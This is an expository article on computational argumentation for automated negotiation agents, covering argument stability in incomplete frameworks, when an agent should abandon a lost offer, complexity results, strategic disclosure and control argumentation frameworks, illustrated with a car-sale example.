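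Adding an argument to the universe can add possible futures but never remove any. A larger universe may therefore overturn a verdict that an argument is stable, but it can never create one. An agent gives up too early if its universe omits real possibilities. If its universe is full of arguments that nobody will ever make, it keeps defending lost offers, which wastes time and, as in the a4 example, may do harm.

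Mailly and Rossit acknowledge that a completely known universe is too strong an assumption in some settings, and suggest allowing uncertainty about attacks as well as arguments. This would suit an agent that does not know its opponent's preferences, because in systems that put preferences into the graph, whether an attack succeeds depends on how an agent ranks the two arguments. If the buyer's agent does not know whether the dealer's agent ranks a4 above a3, it can treat the attack of a4 on a3 as one that may or may not exist.

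### Turning the futures into one search

Listing the futures one by one soon becomes impossible, but Mailly and Rossit show that a single structure, an incomplete argumentation framework, can represent them all. It divides arguments into certain ones, which are definitely present, and uncertain ones, which may or may not be. A completion contains every certain argument, any selection of the uncertain ones, and all the attacks between the arguments it contains. To check stability, the agent treats the arguments already put forward as certain and the rest of the universe as uncertain, so the completions are exactly the future frameworks. In the example, the certain arguments are p1, p2, p3, a1, a2 and a3, the uncertain ones are a4, a5 and a6, and the eight completions are the eight rows of the table.

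Stability then depends on two properties that researchers had already studied for incomplete frameworks. An argument is necessarily accepted if it is accepted in every completion, and possibly accepted if it is accepted in at least one. It is stable exactly when it is necessarily accepted or not possibly accepted. An agent considering a goal switch only needs to check whether the argument for its favourite offer is possibly credulously accepted. Baumeister, Järvisalo and colleagues (2021), in *Acceptance in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks*, describe an argument that fails this check as "a hopeless case".

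They answer such questions with a SAT solver, a program that looks for values of yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of conditions. For the petrol car, one set of variables records which unspoken arguments come up and another records which arguments belong to the extension. The conditions are that p1 is in the extension, that no member attacks another, and that every argument that is present but outside the extension is attacked by at least one member. If the solver finds such values, the values describe a future and an extension in which p1 wins. If it proves that there are none, p1 is hopeless.

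If p1 is in the extension, a1, a2 and a3 must be outside it, so members of the extension must attack all three. Only a6 attacks a1 and only a5 attacks a2, so both must be members, but they attack each other. The solver can therefore reject the petrol car in a few steps, without going through the eight futures or considering a4.

An agent can also test an offer that nobody has argued for yet. The argument for that offer is uncertain, so it cannot be necessarily accepted, because some completions do not contain it. Baumeister and colleagues note that the agent can check whether it is possibly accepted by moving it to the certain arguments and running the same check. The agent can thus find out that a proposal is hopeless before making it.

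### What the check costs

In the worst case, every known method for answering these questions takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the framework. Theorists still rank such problems by difficulty, using the polynomial hierarchy. P, at the bottom, contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The first level contains NP, where every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and coNP, where every "no" answer has one. Problems on the second level involve one search nested inside another, and the third level adds a further layer.

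The 2020 paper by Mailly and Rossit gave only lower and upper bounds on the complexity of checking stability, and in most cases the two did not match. Baumeister and colleagues found the exact complexity level for each kind of acceptance in incomplete frameworks, and Odekerken, Borg and Bex extended these results to arguments that are out or undecided. The table shows the bounds next to the exact levels for the two verdicts that make an argument stable. "Some" means the argument must belong to at least one extension, and "every" means it must belong to all.

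| Extensions | Bounds from Mailly and Rossit (both verdicts together) | Exact level: accepted in every future | Exact level: accepted in no future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, some | NP-hard, at most level 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Stable, every | coNP-hard, at most level 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Complete, some | NP-hard, at most level 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Complete, every | P-hard, at most level 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grounded | P-hard, at most level 1 | 1 | 1 |
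| Preferred, some | NP-hard, at most level 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Preferred, every | level-2-hard, at most level 3 | 2 | 3 |

The test for a goal switch is the last column in the rows marked "some". It is coNP-complete, and so on the first level, for all of these kinds of extension. To show that an offer is not hopeless, the solver needs only one future and one suitable set of arguments that contains the offer. It can look for both at once, so there is no nesting. Preferred extensions do not make the test harder, even though checking that a set is as large as possible is difficult, because an argument is in some preferred extension exactly when it is in some admissible set. The solver can therefore look for an admissible set instead.

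A guarantee that an offer will stay credulously accepted is harder to establish, because every future must have an extension that contains the offer, and that extension may differ from one future to the next. A program has to search for a future that breaks the guarantee and, for each candidate, search for an extension that contains the offer. Under skeptical acceptance the difficulty is reversed. A single future with one extension that omits the offer refutes a guarantee, whereas showing that an offer could still be in every extension requires finding a future and then checking all its extensions.

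Checking the skeptical guarantee for stable extensions is relatively easy only because every argument counts as skeptically accepted in a future that has no stable extension. If the agent also requires every future to have at least one stable extension, the problem moves up to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

Odekerken, Borg and Bex show that deciding whether an argument A is out is as hard as deciding whether an argument is accepted. Their proof adds a new argument B whose only attacker is A. B then belongs to an extension exactly when something in the extension attacks A, so a program that checks whether B is accepted also checks whether A is out.

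Allowing uncertain attacks does not raise these levels, since the results of Baumeister and colleagues cover both kinds of uncertainty. In *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments*, Xiong and Zhang (2025) represent uncertain arguments using uncertain attacks. They add one new argument that nothing attacks, and give it an uncertain attack on each uncertain argument. If the attack is present, its target can never be accepted or have any effect, so the target is effectively absent.

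The method of Baumeister and colleagues calls the solver once for problems on the first level. For higher levels, the solver proposes a future and a second call tests whether that future settles the question. If not, the program rules out that future and others that would fail for the same reason, then tries again. They report that this works well in practice.

### Which missing argument would matter

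If an offer is neither safe nor hopeless, whether it is accepted depends on arguments that nobody has made yet, and the agent may want to know which ones. Odekerken, Borg and Bex call an uncertain argument relevant if settling it may be a necessary part of making the outcome certain. Under an equivalent test that is easier to use, adding an argument is relevant to an offer's acceptance if, for some way of settling everything else, the offer is accepted with the argument but not without it. Removing an argument, which means making certain that it will never come up, is relevant if, for some way of settling everything else, the offer is accepted only when the argument is absent.

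In the original universe, with stable extensions, only a4 is relevant to any of the offers. The hybrid is credulously accepted when a4 is absent and rejected when it is present, regardless of a5 and a6. The electric car is skeptically accepted exactly when a4 is present. No argument is relevant to the petrol car, which loses in every future. The buyer's agent can therefore ignore any discussion of how far the buyer drives.

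The free fuel offer makes it possible for the petrol car to win, but only if a4, a5 and a7 all come up. All three are relevant to it. Whether a6 comes up makes no difference, since a7 answers the objection about fuel and a5 can defend itself against a6. By the rule for goal switches, the buyer's agent should keep defending the petrol car, and its only argument is a4. But a4 also eliminates the hybrid, so if a5 or a7 then turns out to be unavailable, the electric car wins.

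If the buyer's agent knows which arguments are relevant, it can find things out in a better order. Before it mentions the weight charge, it can ask its owner about the long drives and check whether the free fuel offer is real. If either answer is no, the petrol car can no longer win, and the agent should leave out a4 and defend the hybrid. If both are yes, putting forward all three arguments leaves a tie between the petrol car and the electric car. This order is better because the agent cannot take back an argument, while asking its owner does not weaken its position in the negotiation.

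Checking relevance is at least as hard as testing for a goal switch. According to Odekerken, Borg and Bex, the problem is on the first level of the polynomial hierarchy for grounded extensions, the second for stable extensions, and the third for skeptical acceptance with preferred extensions. In *Finding Relevant Updates in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks*, Odekerken (2024) published the first algorithms that list every relevant argument and attack, and suggested that negotiating agents could use them to choose moves that help their preferred offer.

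Odekerken tested the algorithms on randomly generated frameworks with 1.5 attacks per argument and between 10% and 40% of the arguments and attacks uncertain. Each run had a limit of 60 seconds on a laptop-class processor. With grounded extensions, the program finished all 100 frameworks of 50 arguments, averaging 0.16 seconds. It finished 86 of the 100 frameworks of 250 arguments, averaging 1.93 seconds on those. With complete extensions and credulous acceptance, a harder problem, it finished every framework of up to 15 arguments but only 89 of 100 with 25 arguments. The algorithms do not cover stable extensions, and random frameworks may be easier or harder than those that arise in a real sale.

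Part of the speed comes from a preliminary step that deletes every argument from which no chain of attacks leads to the argument of interest. This step would help less in a negotiation, because the offers attack one another. An objection to the hybrid also reaches the petrol car through the hybrid, and the same holds for every objection to an offer and every reply to such an objection. Only arguments that have no bearing on any offer can be deleted. With stable extensions, even deleting those could change the result, because one unconnected argument that attacks itself is enough to leave the whole framework without a stable extension.

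Xiong and Zhang study a related question that is often much easier. They ask whether a given set of arguments is an extension in every completion, in none, or in some. They prove that the set is an extension in all completions or in none exactly when no uncertain argument or attack is relevant to it. Identifying the relevant ones takes polynomial time for stable and complete extensions. For preferred extensions, the problem is on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. For grounded extensions, they show that it is in NP but do not determine its exact complexity.

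Checking whether a particular set remains a stable extension is easier, but a negotiator needs to know whether an offer still belongs to any stable extension. After the first move of the dealer's agent, {a1, a2, a3, p2} is a stable extension. It attacks none of a4, a5 and a6, so it stops being one as soon as any of them comes up. All three are therefore relevant to the set, but only a4 is relevant to the hybrid. If a5 comes up, the hybrid survives in a different extension, {a1, a3, a5, p2}. An agent that looked only at the original set would overestimate the danger to the hybrid.

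Xiong and Zhang also define a stronger notion of relevance. Adding an argument is strongly relevant if the desired result is impossible without it. They develop this notion for sets of arguments but note that it carries over to single arguments, where their first results suggest that it is usually easier to check than ordinary relevance. For credulous acceptance, this is because the agent can reuse the test for a goal switch. To find out whether the petrol car depends on the free fuel offer, the agent deletes a7 from the universe and checks whether p1 is now hopeless. Without a7, the universe is the original one, in which the petrol car never wins, so a7 is strongly relevant. The same is true of a4 and a5.

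All these methods assume that any combination of the unspoken arguments can come up. But real arguments rest on facts, and some facts exclude others. Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues, in *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information*, study stability and relevance in ASPIC+, where a program builds its arguments from facts and rules. If a5 and a6 required opposite answers to the same question about the buyer's mileage, the two futures that contain both could never occur. The petrol car cannot win either way, but in another negotiation an offer might win only in such an impossible future, and an agent that knew only the arguments and attacks would keep defending it.

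## Does giving up a lost offer improve the outcome?

Mailly and Rossit expect two benefits from a goal switch: the debate takes fewer rounds, and the agent may end up with a better deal. Their case has five steps:

1. The universe holds every argument that anyone could raise.
2. The argument for the agent's favourite offer is rejected in every future.
3. Defending that offer is therefore wasted effort.
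4. The agent's second choice is the best offer it can still get.
5. Proposing the second choice now brings a better deal, or the same deal sooner.

If steps 1 and 2 are true, the favourite is certainly lost, regardless of who speaks or in what order. Steps 3 to 5 are claims about bargaining, and they can be false even when the favourite is lost.

### Arguments that nobody listed

The free fuel offer in the previous section showed how one overlooked argument can rescue a "hopeless" car. An agent may overlook an argument through carelessness, but some arguments are hard to list because they depend on what the other side will say. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2013) gives a courtroom example. The prosecution has found the suspect's ID card near the scene of a murder, and the suspect answers that a thief had taken it. When accused of being at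 the scene, the suspect claims to have been at facility A at the time. But nobody can enter facility A without an ID card, so the prosecution can now argue that the suspect still had the card. The prosecution could not have listed this argument beforehand without foreseeing the alibi.

An agent can partly protect itself by repeating the test whenever something unexpected comes up. If a new argument makes the petrol car defensible again, the agent can go back to defending it, as long as it has not yet agreed to buy another car.

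Step 1 also requires more than the agent needs, because a single objection that nobody can ever answer makes an offer hopeless. If another customer has already bought the petrol car, the buyer's agent can safely drop it, even if its universe is missing many arguments about fuel and city charges. The verdict in the three-car example is more fragile, because it depends on two replies contradicting each other, and one overlooked reply can reverse it.

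### Who holds the arguments

The futures include the arguments that might come up, but not who would have to raise them or whose turn it is. An offer can therefore be lost in practice even if it could still win according to the test.

An example with two arguments shows this. The buyer's agent has stated p1, the argument for the petrol car. The only other argument in the universe is k, that the manufacturer has recalled the car and has no fix. Nothing attacks k. p1 is accepted in the future without k and rejected in the future with it, so p1 is not stable and the buyer's agent keeps defending it. But if the dealer's agent knows about the recall and is trying to sell a different car, it will mention the recall as soon as the petrol car is about to be chosen.

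The same thing happens with arguments that would help. In the universe with the free fuel offer, the petrol car can win only if somebody mentions the free fuel. If only the dealer's agent can mention it, and that agent wants to sell the electric car, it will keep quiet. The test still counts the agent mentioning it as a possible future.

*Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* (Maher, 2020) divides arguments into those both players know, those only the proponent can use, and those only the opponent can use. The proponent wants one particular argument accepted, and the opponent wants to prevent this. They take turns adding their own arguments, and a player who cannot bring the debate to the state it wants on its turn loses.

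The rule for giving up is much stricter in Maher's game than under the stability test, which checks whether any possible future contains a win. In Maher's game, a player is finished once its own arguments cannot restore its position on the current turn.

| Situation | Stability test | Maher's game | Can the petrol car win if the dealer's agent plays well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original three-car universe | drop it | drop it | no |
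| The same universe with the free fuel offer, which only the dealer's agent can mention | keep defending it | drop it | no |
| An unanswerable recall that only the dealer's agent can mention | keep defending it | keep defending it until the recall comes up | no |

The stability test's results do hold against any opponent. By contrast, an agent that gave up because of the recall might be making a mistake, since the dealer's agent may not know about it. To do better than the test, an agent has to estimate how likely its opponent is to have an argument and use it.

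The computation is hard even when ownership is tracked. With stable extensions, Maher finds that it is NP-complete to decide whether the proponent has arguments that would put an offer back into at least one extension. The opponent has to keep the offer out of every extension, which is a problem on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the proponent needs the offer in every extension, the two complexities swap. With the grounded extension, both players' problems are NP-complete. Each player has to solve its problem again on every turn, because it does not know the other's arguments and so cannot plan for the replies.

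### Uses for a lost offer

Step 3 assumes that an agent defends an offer only to win the debate, but a buyer's agent may have another reason. If it keeps arguing for the petrol car, it can later present giving up that car as a concession and ask for a discount on the hybrid in return. This works only while the dealer's agent believes the petrol car could still win. If both agents know the whole universe, the dealer's agent can see that the buyer's agent is giving up nothing.

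An agent may also win by wearing its opponent down. *Automata for Infinite Argumentation Structures* (Baroni, Cerutti and colleagues, 2013) discusses earlier research on "stone-walling", in which one party repeats its claim and dismisses every objection. When both parties do it, the dispute ends only if one of them tires. Programs don't tire, but their owners may have deadlines, so an agent whose owner can wait could gain by stone-walling. Many protocols, including the one by Amgoud and colleagues, prevent this by forbidding repetition.

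Despite these gains, an agent that keeps arguing may harm itself. The buyer's agent in the three-car example would have eliminated the hybrid by using a4, its argument about the weight charge. Maher proves a related result, that a player with a single aim never gains by adding arguments it does not need to achieve that aim on that turn, and sometimes loses by adding them. In his example, the opponent could win by attacking the proponent's main argument and then defeating the reply. But on its first turn it also puts forward an unnecessary second argument, which attacks the argument it needs later, so it loses.

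Using the fewest possible arguments is a different policy, and it can be a mistake. In another of Maher's examples, a player has to defeat two arguments and can use either one argument that attacks both or two separate ones. The player who uses the single argument loses, because the other side has a reply that defeats it. The player would have won with the two separate arguments, because the same reply defeats only one of them.

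### A second choice that only ties

Step 4 treats the best offer that is still possible as the best one to pursue. The two can differ when pursuing an offer has a drawback, such as losing another offer. Suppose the buyer scores the hybrid at 0.6 and the electric car at 0.5 with a discount that ends today, or 0.2 without it. If the agent spends the day arguing for the hybrid and fails, the buyer is left with the electric car at full price. Arguing for the hybrid is better than taking the discount only if the chance of success is above 75%, since 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5. The stability test shows only that the chance is not zero. An agent should also stop moving down its ranking when it reaches an offer that is worse for its owner than no deal.

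Step 5 has a larger gap. In the three-car example, the switch leaves the hybrid tied with the electric car. The dealer's agent prefers the electric car, which belongs to a stable extension in every future, so it has no reason to accept the hybrid. Mailly and Rossit correctly say that the buyer's agent can propose its second-best option, but they give no rule for what happens when the other agent refuses, and the benefit of switching depends entirely on that rule.

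One could make an agent propose something else when it has no new arguments, as Amgoud and colleagues do. The buyer's agent would then run out of useful arguments immediately, because its only remaining argument, a4, would eliminate the hybrid. It would have to accept the electric car unless the dealer's agent ran out too.

Another possibility is a neutral rule for choosing between tied extensions, meaning one whose result does not depend on the names of the agents or the arguments. Pan, Larson and Rahwan prove in *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics* that no deterministic rule of this kind exists. If two agents each hold one argument and the arguments attack each other, only the names distinguish the two extensions, so any fixed choice favours one agent. Their theorem concerns preferred extensions, which are the same as the stable ones in this tie.

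The agents could toss a coin. With the scores above and no discount, the buyer's expected value would be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, twice the value of the electric car the buyer would have got if the agent had used a4. The goal switch would then be worthwhile, but the coin toss also gives agents a new reason to hide arguments. Pan and colleagues construct a case in which an agent wants one of its two arguments accepted. If it discloses both, one of the three preferred extensions contains the argument it wants accepted. If it hides the other argument, there are only two extensions, and one of them contains it. When every extension is equally likely, hiding the other argument raises the agent's chance from 1/3 to 1/2.

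They also consider the ideal extension, the largest admissible set contained in every preferred extension. There is always exactly one, so the rule needs no coin toss, and agents have less reason to hide arguments. But it does not help here, because in a tie it contains neither offer and the buyer gets no car.

If the two owners agreed on a judge, the judge could decide. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, study a judge who knows less than the two debaters and announces in advance how their arguments will determine the winner. Debaters can use only arguments that the facts allow. In the paper's running example, a politician wants to know whether minimum wage rises have tended to go with higher or lower productivity, and asks two economists with opposite views for four historical examples each. One has 32 suitable examples and the other has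 8, so both can supply four, and the politician learns nothing when they do.

The politician can still find out which economist has more examples. Before the debate, the politician ranks every possible set of four examples at random and promises to side with whoever submits the higher-ranked set. An economist with 32 examples can make 35,960 different sets of four, while one with 8 can make only 70, so the economist with fewer examples holds the top-ranked set about 0.2% of the time. Rules with no error are harder to find, since Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

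Their method requires the judge to consider one answer better than the other. The judge can't rank the hybrid and the electric car without first deciding how to weigh the buyer's interests against the dealer's. If the judge goes by the total of the two scores, the agents have a reason to exaggerate their scores.

### An opponent who expects the switch

Rahwan and Larson (2009), in *Argumentation and Game Theory*, analyse a small game in which both agents look ahead, not just one. Alice wants to go to the ballet and Brian wants to go to a soccer match. For each of them, an evening at their preferred event is worth 2, an evening at the other's is worth 1, and an evening at home is worth 0. Each also has an objection that the other cannot answer. Alice can say that she is too sick to be outdoors, and Brian can say that his ex-wife, whom Alice cannot stand, will be at the ballet. They do whatever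 the grounded extension supports. If both raise their objections, it supports neither outing and they stay at home.

Alice and Brian take turns, one argument at a time, and anyone who passes must stay silent from then on. If Alice opens by proposing the ballet, Brian mentions his ex-wife. Alice could then say that she is sick, but they would stay at home, so she keeps quiet and they go to the match. Alice therefore does better by first saying that she is sick, before anyone has suggested the match. Brian could respond by mentioning his ex-wife, but they would again stay at home, so he lets the ballet go ahead and gets 1 instead of 0. If Brian speaks first, he can do the same to Alice by opening with his ex-wife.

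Once Alice has said that she is sick, the match is rejected whatever happens next. Brian's best response is to switch goals, and this works as Mailly and Rossit promise. There is no tie because the only argument attacking the ballet is the objection about his ex-wife, which Brian withholds. But Alice opened with her objection because she expected him to switch. If she had known that Brian would mention his ex-wife no matter what, she would have done better to go to the match, because opening with her sickness would have earned her 0. The match would have given her 1 and Brian 2.

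An agent that has already lost its favourite offer therefore does better if it is willing to switch, but it can lose that offer because the other agent knows it will switch. This gives its owner a reason to hide the agent's rule for giving up, or to give it a credible threat. Threats are risky, though, because if Alice and Brian both committed to retaliating and either used an objection, they would stay at home. The example also assumes that both of them know all four arguments and each other's preferences.

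### When it pays to tell everything

Alice and Brian each do better by holding something back, as the buyer's agent does with a4. Rahwan and Larson (2008), in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, study when an agent has no reason to hold anything back. Mechanism design is the part of game theory that looks for rules under which self-interested participants behave well. In their model, all agents submit arguments at the same time, and a judge accepts the grounded extension of everything submitted. Agents can withhold arguments but cannot make them up, because a verifier would detect the false ones. The rule is strategy-proof if full disclosure is every agent's best choice no matter what the others submit.

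It isn't strategy-proof in general. Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, give an example with a chain of four arguments, which the car sale from the first section can illustrate in simplified form:

- B: buy the electric car, because it costs less to run
- C: the running-cost figures are wrong (attacks B)
- D: an independent tester updated the figures (attacks C)
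- E: the tester's update covered a different model (attacks D)

One agent holds arguments B and E and wants the judge to accept B. Two other agents hold C and D. If everyone discloses everything, the judge accepts E and C and rejects B. If the first agent hides E, the judge accepts D and B. Disclosing E therefore undermines the agent's own case, although E and B do not contradict each other.

An argument works against another if it reaches it through an odd number of attacks, and in its favour if the number is even. Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé prove that full disclosure is every agent's best choice if no agent holds an argument that reaches that agent's target through an odd number of attacks. Each agent can check this without knowing which arguments the others hold. If agents can invent arguments, the theorem also requires that no argument an agent lacks reaches that agent's target through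 an even number of attacks, because the agent might gain by making such an argument up.

The 2008 paper deals with agents that want as many of their arguments accepted as possible, for example because it is embarrassing to have an argument rejected. It contains a similar theorem, that disclosure is best if and only if none of an agent's arguments reaches another of its own through an odd number of attacks. The "only if" part is false. Suppose the agent that holds B and E also holds G, an unanswerable objection to C. All three of its arguments are then accepted whatever the others submit, so it should disclose them all, even though E still reaches B through three attacks. Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé use this graph to show that their own condition is sufficient but not necessary.

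These guarantees rarely apply to negotiation. With two mutually exclusive offers, an objection to the rival offer reaches the agent's own offer through two attacks, which is harmless. With three offers, an objection to the electric car can also reach the petrol car through three attacks, first on the electric car, then on the hybrid, then on the petrol car. The theorem therefore does not cover an agent that wants the petrol car and has any objection to a rival, although disclosing the objection may still be the agent's best choice.

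Switching goals can also change which arguments are worth hiding. For example, a4 helps the petrol car but attacks the hybrid. The guarantee that Pan and colleagues prove for random choice doesn't help either, because it requires that an agent's other arguments have no connection at all with the one it wants accepted. In a negotiation, that rules out every argument relevant to any of the offers.

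Without a guarantee, an agent has to work out what to say. Saying everything can backfire, and so can saying as little as possible, as two examples by Governatori and colleagues show. In the first, recast here as a car sale, a buyer's agent can argue for the petrol car on the grounds that it fits the budget and that the buyer drives long distances and needs the range. The agent wins if it mentions only the budget, but if it adds the long distances, the dealer's agent can use them to argue that the car would cost too much in fuel.

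In the other example, the buyer's agent again argues from the budget. The dealer's agent replies that the buyer lives in the country, so drives a lot and would pay too much for fuel. This reply defeats the budget argument unless the buyer's agent adds that the buyer works from home and drives little.

If both players had complete information, the game would last one move, since either player could compute the result. Governatori and colleagues prove that when each player's rules are private, choosing which rules to play on a given turn is NP-complete. This holds even though, in their logic, checking whether a set of rules proves a conclusion takes only polynomial time.

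### False arguments and changes of mind

Two trading programs may not have a verifier, though it is reasonable to assume one in a court that punishes perjury. *Formulating Manipulable Argumentation with Intra-/Inter-Agent Preferences* (Arisaka, Hagiwara and Ito, 2019) lets agents withhold arguments, state false ones and claim attacks that do not exist. Its example is a game of Mafia with three players left: a killer, a detective who knows everyone's role, and a civilian who knows only their own. Two votes against a player decide the game. The detective accuses the killer, who then claims to be the detective and accuses the real detective of being the killer.

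Each agent in their model uses two kinds of preference. The first ranks the arguments that the agent knows to be true above the rest, and reverses any attack on them. The detective knows who the killer is, so the killer's claims fail in the detective's version of the graph. The second ranks the other agents by trustworthiness. An agent trusts another less after detecting a lie, which affects whose arguments it accepts later. The civilian knows only that they are a civilian, so they cannot tell which of the other two players is lying. The method therefore gives little protection to an agent that knows little about the matter in dispute.

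Arisaka and colleagues criticise an earlier test for deception, and their criticism also applies to goal switching. The test flags an agent that puts forward two arguments linked by a chain of an odd number of attacks, if every argument in the chain is its own. In their game, the civilian first guesses that one player is the killer and then, after hearing more, accuses the other. The test would classify this honest change of mind as a lie. A goal switch has the same form. The buyer's agent argues first for the petrol car and then for the hybrid, and the two arguments attack each other, so an opponent using the test would mark the agent as a liar for conceding.

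The opposite mistake is also possible, because a liar who has to contradict an earlier claim can make the reversal look like a change of mind by announcing that the old and new claims attack each other. Arisaka and colleagues propose that each agent compare what another agent claims with what that other agent must know to be true. They leave experiments to later work.

### When three agents negotiate

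In a negotiation between two agents, both see every move, and a rule against repetition guarantees an end. Under Mailly and Rossit's rule an agent with a fixed universe also never returns to an offer it has dropped. With three agents these safeguards can disappear, as Baroni and colleagues show in an example about exchanging resources. Each agent owns one of three resources (a, b and c), knows what one other agent owns, and knows nobody else's preferences:

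| Agent | Owns | Knows | Preferences, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | agent 2 owns b | a, b, c |
| 2 | b | agent 3 owns a | c, a, b |
| 3 | a | agent 1 owns c | b, c, a |

Each agent proposes the only improvement it knows. Agent 1 offers c to agent 2 for b, agent 2 offers b to agent 3 for a, and agent 3 offers a to agent 1 for c. Each then receives a better proposal than the one it sent. Agent 1, for instance, asked for b, its second choice, and could now have a, its favourite.

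An agent must withdraw its own offer before accepting an incompatible one, so all three withdraw at the same time. With no offer left to accept, each agent repeats its original one, and the cycle goes on forever. In the argumentation framework, every withdrawal attacks an offer and every renewed offer attacks the withdrawal, so the number of arguments grows without limit. Dung's theory allows infinite frameworks, but this one cannot fit in a finite universe like the one Mailly and Rossit use.

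The agents fail even though a good deal exists. If agent 3 gave a to agent 1, agent 1 gave c to agent 2 and agent 2 gave b to agent 3, each would get its favourite. They could also reach this outcome through two ordinary exchanges. Agents 1 and 3 would swap first, giving agent 1 its favourite, and then agents 2 and 3 would swap b for c, giving them theirs. Acting one at a time would be enough to start these exchanges, because agent 1 could withdraw its offer and accept agent 3's before agent 3 withdrew it.

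A rule against repeating offers would end the cycle only after all three agents had withdrawn, so nobody would have traded. Baroni and colleagues describe an authority that sees every message and every agent's holdings, though not their preferences, and can help the agents out of such situations. They also report a general result from earlier work that no algorithm can guarantee that agents will settle on which arguments to accept if they can join and leave freely, act at different times and keep the structure of their arguments private.

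## Choosing arguments for an opponent who is only partly known

The stability test treats every unspoken argument as one that may or may not come up. But an agent chooses whether to use its own arguments, and can only guess what its opponent already believes. Dimopoulos, Mailly and Moraitis (2018) treat these separately in *Control Argumentation Frameworks*, so an agent can look for a set of its own arguments that will work whatever the opponent turns out to believe. They built a negotiation method on this idea in *Argumentation-based Negotiation with Incomplete Opponent Profiles* (2019), and added theorems in *Arguing and negotiating using incomplete negotiators profiles* (2021).

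Mailly and Rossit's test applies to one debate that both agents share. In this section, each agent instead has its own arguments and attacks, which Dimopoulos and colleagues call its personal theory. An offer succeeds when the other agent accepts it under its own theory, so the agent making the offer (the proponent) needs a model of that theory.

### A model in three parts

The 2021 paper works through an example with two agents, alpha and beta, and a single offer. Its arguments are abstract, but they fit the sale of a used hybrid, with alpha as the buyer's agent and beta as the dealer's. The letters come from the paper and are unrelated to those in the first section's example.

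| Argument | Content | Attacks | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Buy the hybrid, because it uses little fuel | none | buyer's agent |
| Y | Sell the hybrid, because it earns a good margin | none | dealer's agent |
| B | The maker recalled this car because of a fault | X, Y | both |
| E | The car's papers are incomplete | X, Y, K | both |
| K | The online register shows complete papers | E | buyer's agent |
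| D | The workshop has repaired the fault | B | dealer's agent |
| F | The missing certificate arrived this morning | E | dealer's agent |

The dealer's agent has answers to both objections, so it accepts Y. The buyer's agent has no answer to the recall. Its stable extensions are {B, K} and {B, E}, and X is in neither. To make the sale, the dealer's agent has to get X accepted in the buyer's theory, which it knows only in part. Its model of that theory is a control argumentation framework, which has three parts:

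- The fixed part contains what the agent is sure its opponent has. Here it contains X, B and K.
- The uncertain part contains what the opponent may or may not have, and the agent has no influence over it. Here it contains E, because the dealer's agent does not know whether the buyer's agent has noticed the problem with the papers.
- The control part contains the agent's own arguments, which it can use or withhold. Here it contains D and F.

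An attack can be uncertain in three ways, all of which occur in the example. First, the attacker may be missing. E certainly attacks X if the buyer's agent has E, but it may not have E. Second, both arguments may be present without one attacking the other. The buyer's agent has heard about the recall, but it may not count the recall against the car. Third, two arguments may certainly conflict without the agent knowing which attacks which. If the buyer trusts the register more than the papers, K attacks E. If the buyer trusts the papers more, E attacks K. If neither is more convincing, they attack each other. Dimopoulos and colleagues point out that unknown preferences can produce the second and third kinds of uncertainty.

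A completion settles all these questions, giving one fully specified version of the opponent. If the buyer's agent lacks E, there is no conflict with K to settle. If it has E, there are three possibilities for the conflict. In each of these four cases, the recall may or may not count against the car, so there are eight completions. With u uncertain arguments, a uncertain attacks and c conflicts of unknown direction, there can be as many as 2^(u+a) × 3^c completions. With ten of each, the maximum is about 62 billion.

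### Arguments that work in every completion

A control configuration is the set of control arguments that an agent decides to use. It succeeds if it gets the target argument accepted in every completion. The negotiation method uses credulous acceptance with stable extensions. The dealer's agent has four configurations to choose from:

| Control arguments used | Completions that accept X | Completions that reject X |
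|---|---|---|
| none | 3 of 8 | those where the recall counts against the car, and one where E attacks K and K does not attack E |
| F | 4 of 8 | those where the recall counts against the car |
| D | 6 of 8 | those where E attacks K and K does not attack E |
| D and F | 8 of 8 | none |

Only the last configuration is safe. (Both versions of the paper also treat X as rejected when E and K attack each other. Under credulous acceptance that is too strict, because K can then defend X against E, but it does not affect the choice of configuration.)

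To find a safe configuration, the agent gives a solver this formula:

∃C ∀V ∃S: S is a stable extension of V with C added, and S contains X

In words, there is a choice of control arguments C such that, for every version V of the opponent, some set S of arguments that this opponent could accept together includes X. The quantifiers are in this order because the agent must choose C before it knows which V it is facing. If "for every version" came first, the formula could be true even when no single C worked for all versions.

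The solver uses the same kind of variables as the SAT check for a hopeless offer, plus a group that records which control arguments the agent uses. The formula must hold for every setting of the variables for uncertain arguments and attacks, whereas the SAT check needs only one setting that works. A conflict of unknown direction needs two variables, one for each direction. Setting both to "no" would remove a conflict that certainly exists, so that setting automatically satisfies the formula. If the formula is true, the values of the control-argument variables give the configuration.

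Several configurations may be safe. In an example from Dimopoulos and colleagues' 2018 paper, an agent can answer two threats with one control argument, or with two others that answer one threat each. The formula does not rank these solutions, but the choice can matter if the opponent has a reply that the model leaves out. In Maher's example, one such reply defeated the single argument but only one of the two separate arguments.

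### One turn of the negotiation

The agents take turns as proponent. On its turn, an agent goes through these steps:

1. It picks its best offer by its own reasons, which means the highest-ranked offer with an accepted practical argument in its own theory.
2. It looks in its model of the opponent for a practical argument that supports the same offer.
3. It checks whether the opponent would accept that argument in every completion without any help. If so, it sends the offer and the argument.
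4. If not, it searches for a safe control configuration. If it finds one, it sends the offer, the argument, the control arguments and their attacks.
5. If there is none, it tries another supporting argument. When it has tried them all, it deletes the offer from its list, along with its own arguments for it, and passes the turn.

The second step is the main difference from protocols in which agents argue from their own theories. Dimopoulos and colleagues describe a seller who recommends an expensive SUV because it brings a high commission. That reason would not persuade the customer, so the seller talks about the smooth ride, the safety features or the status of the brand.

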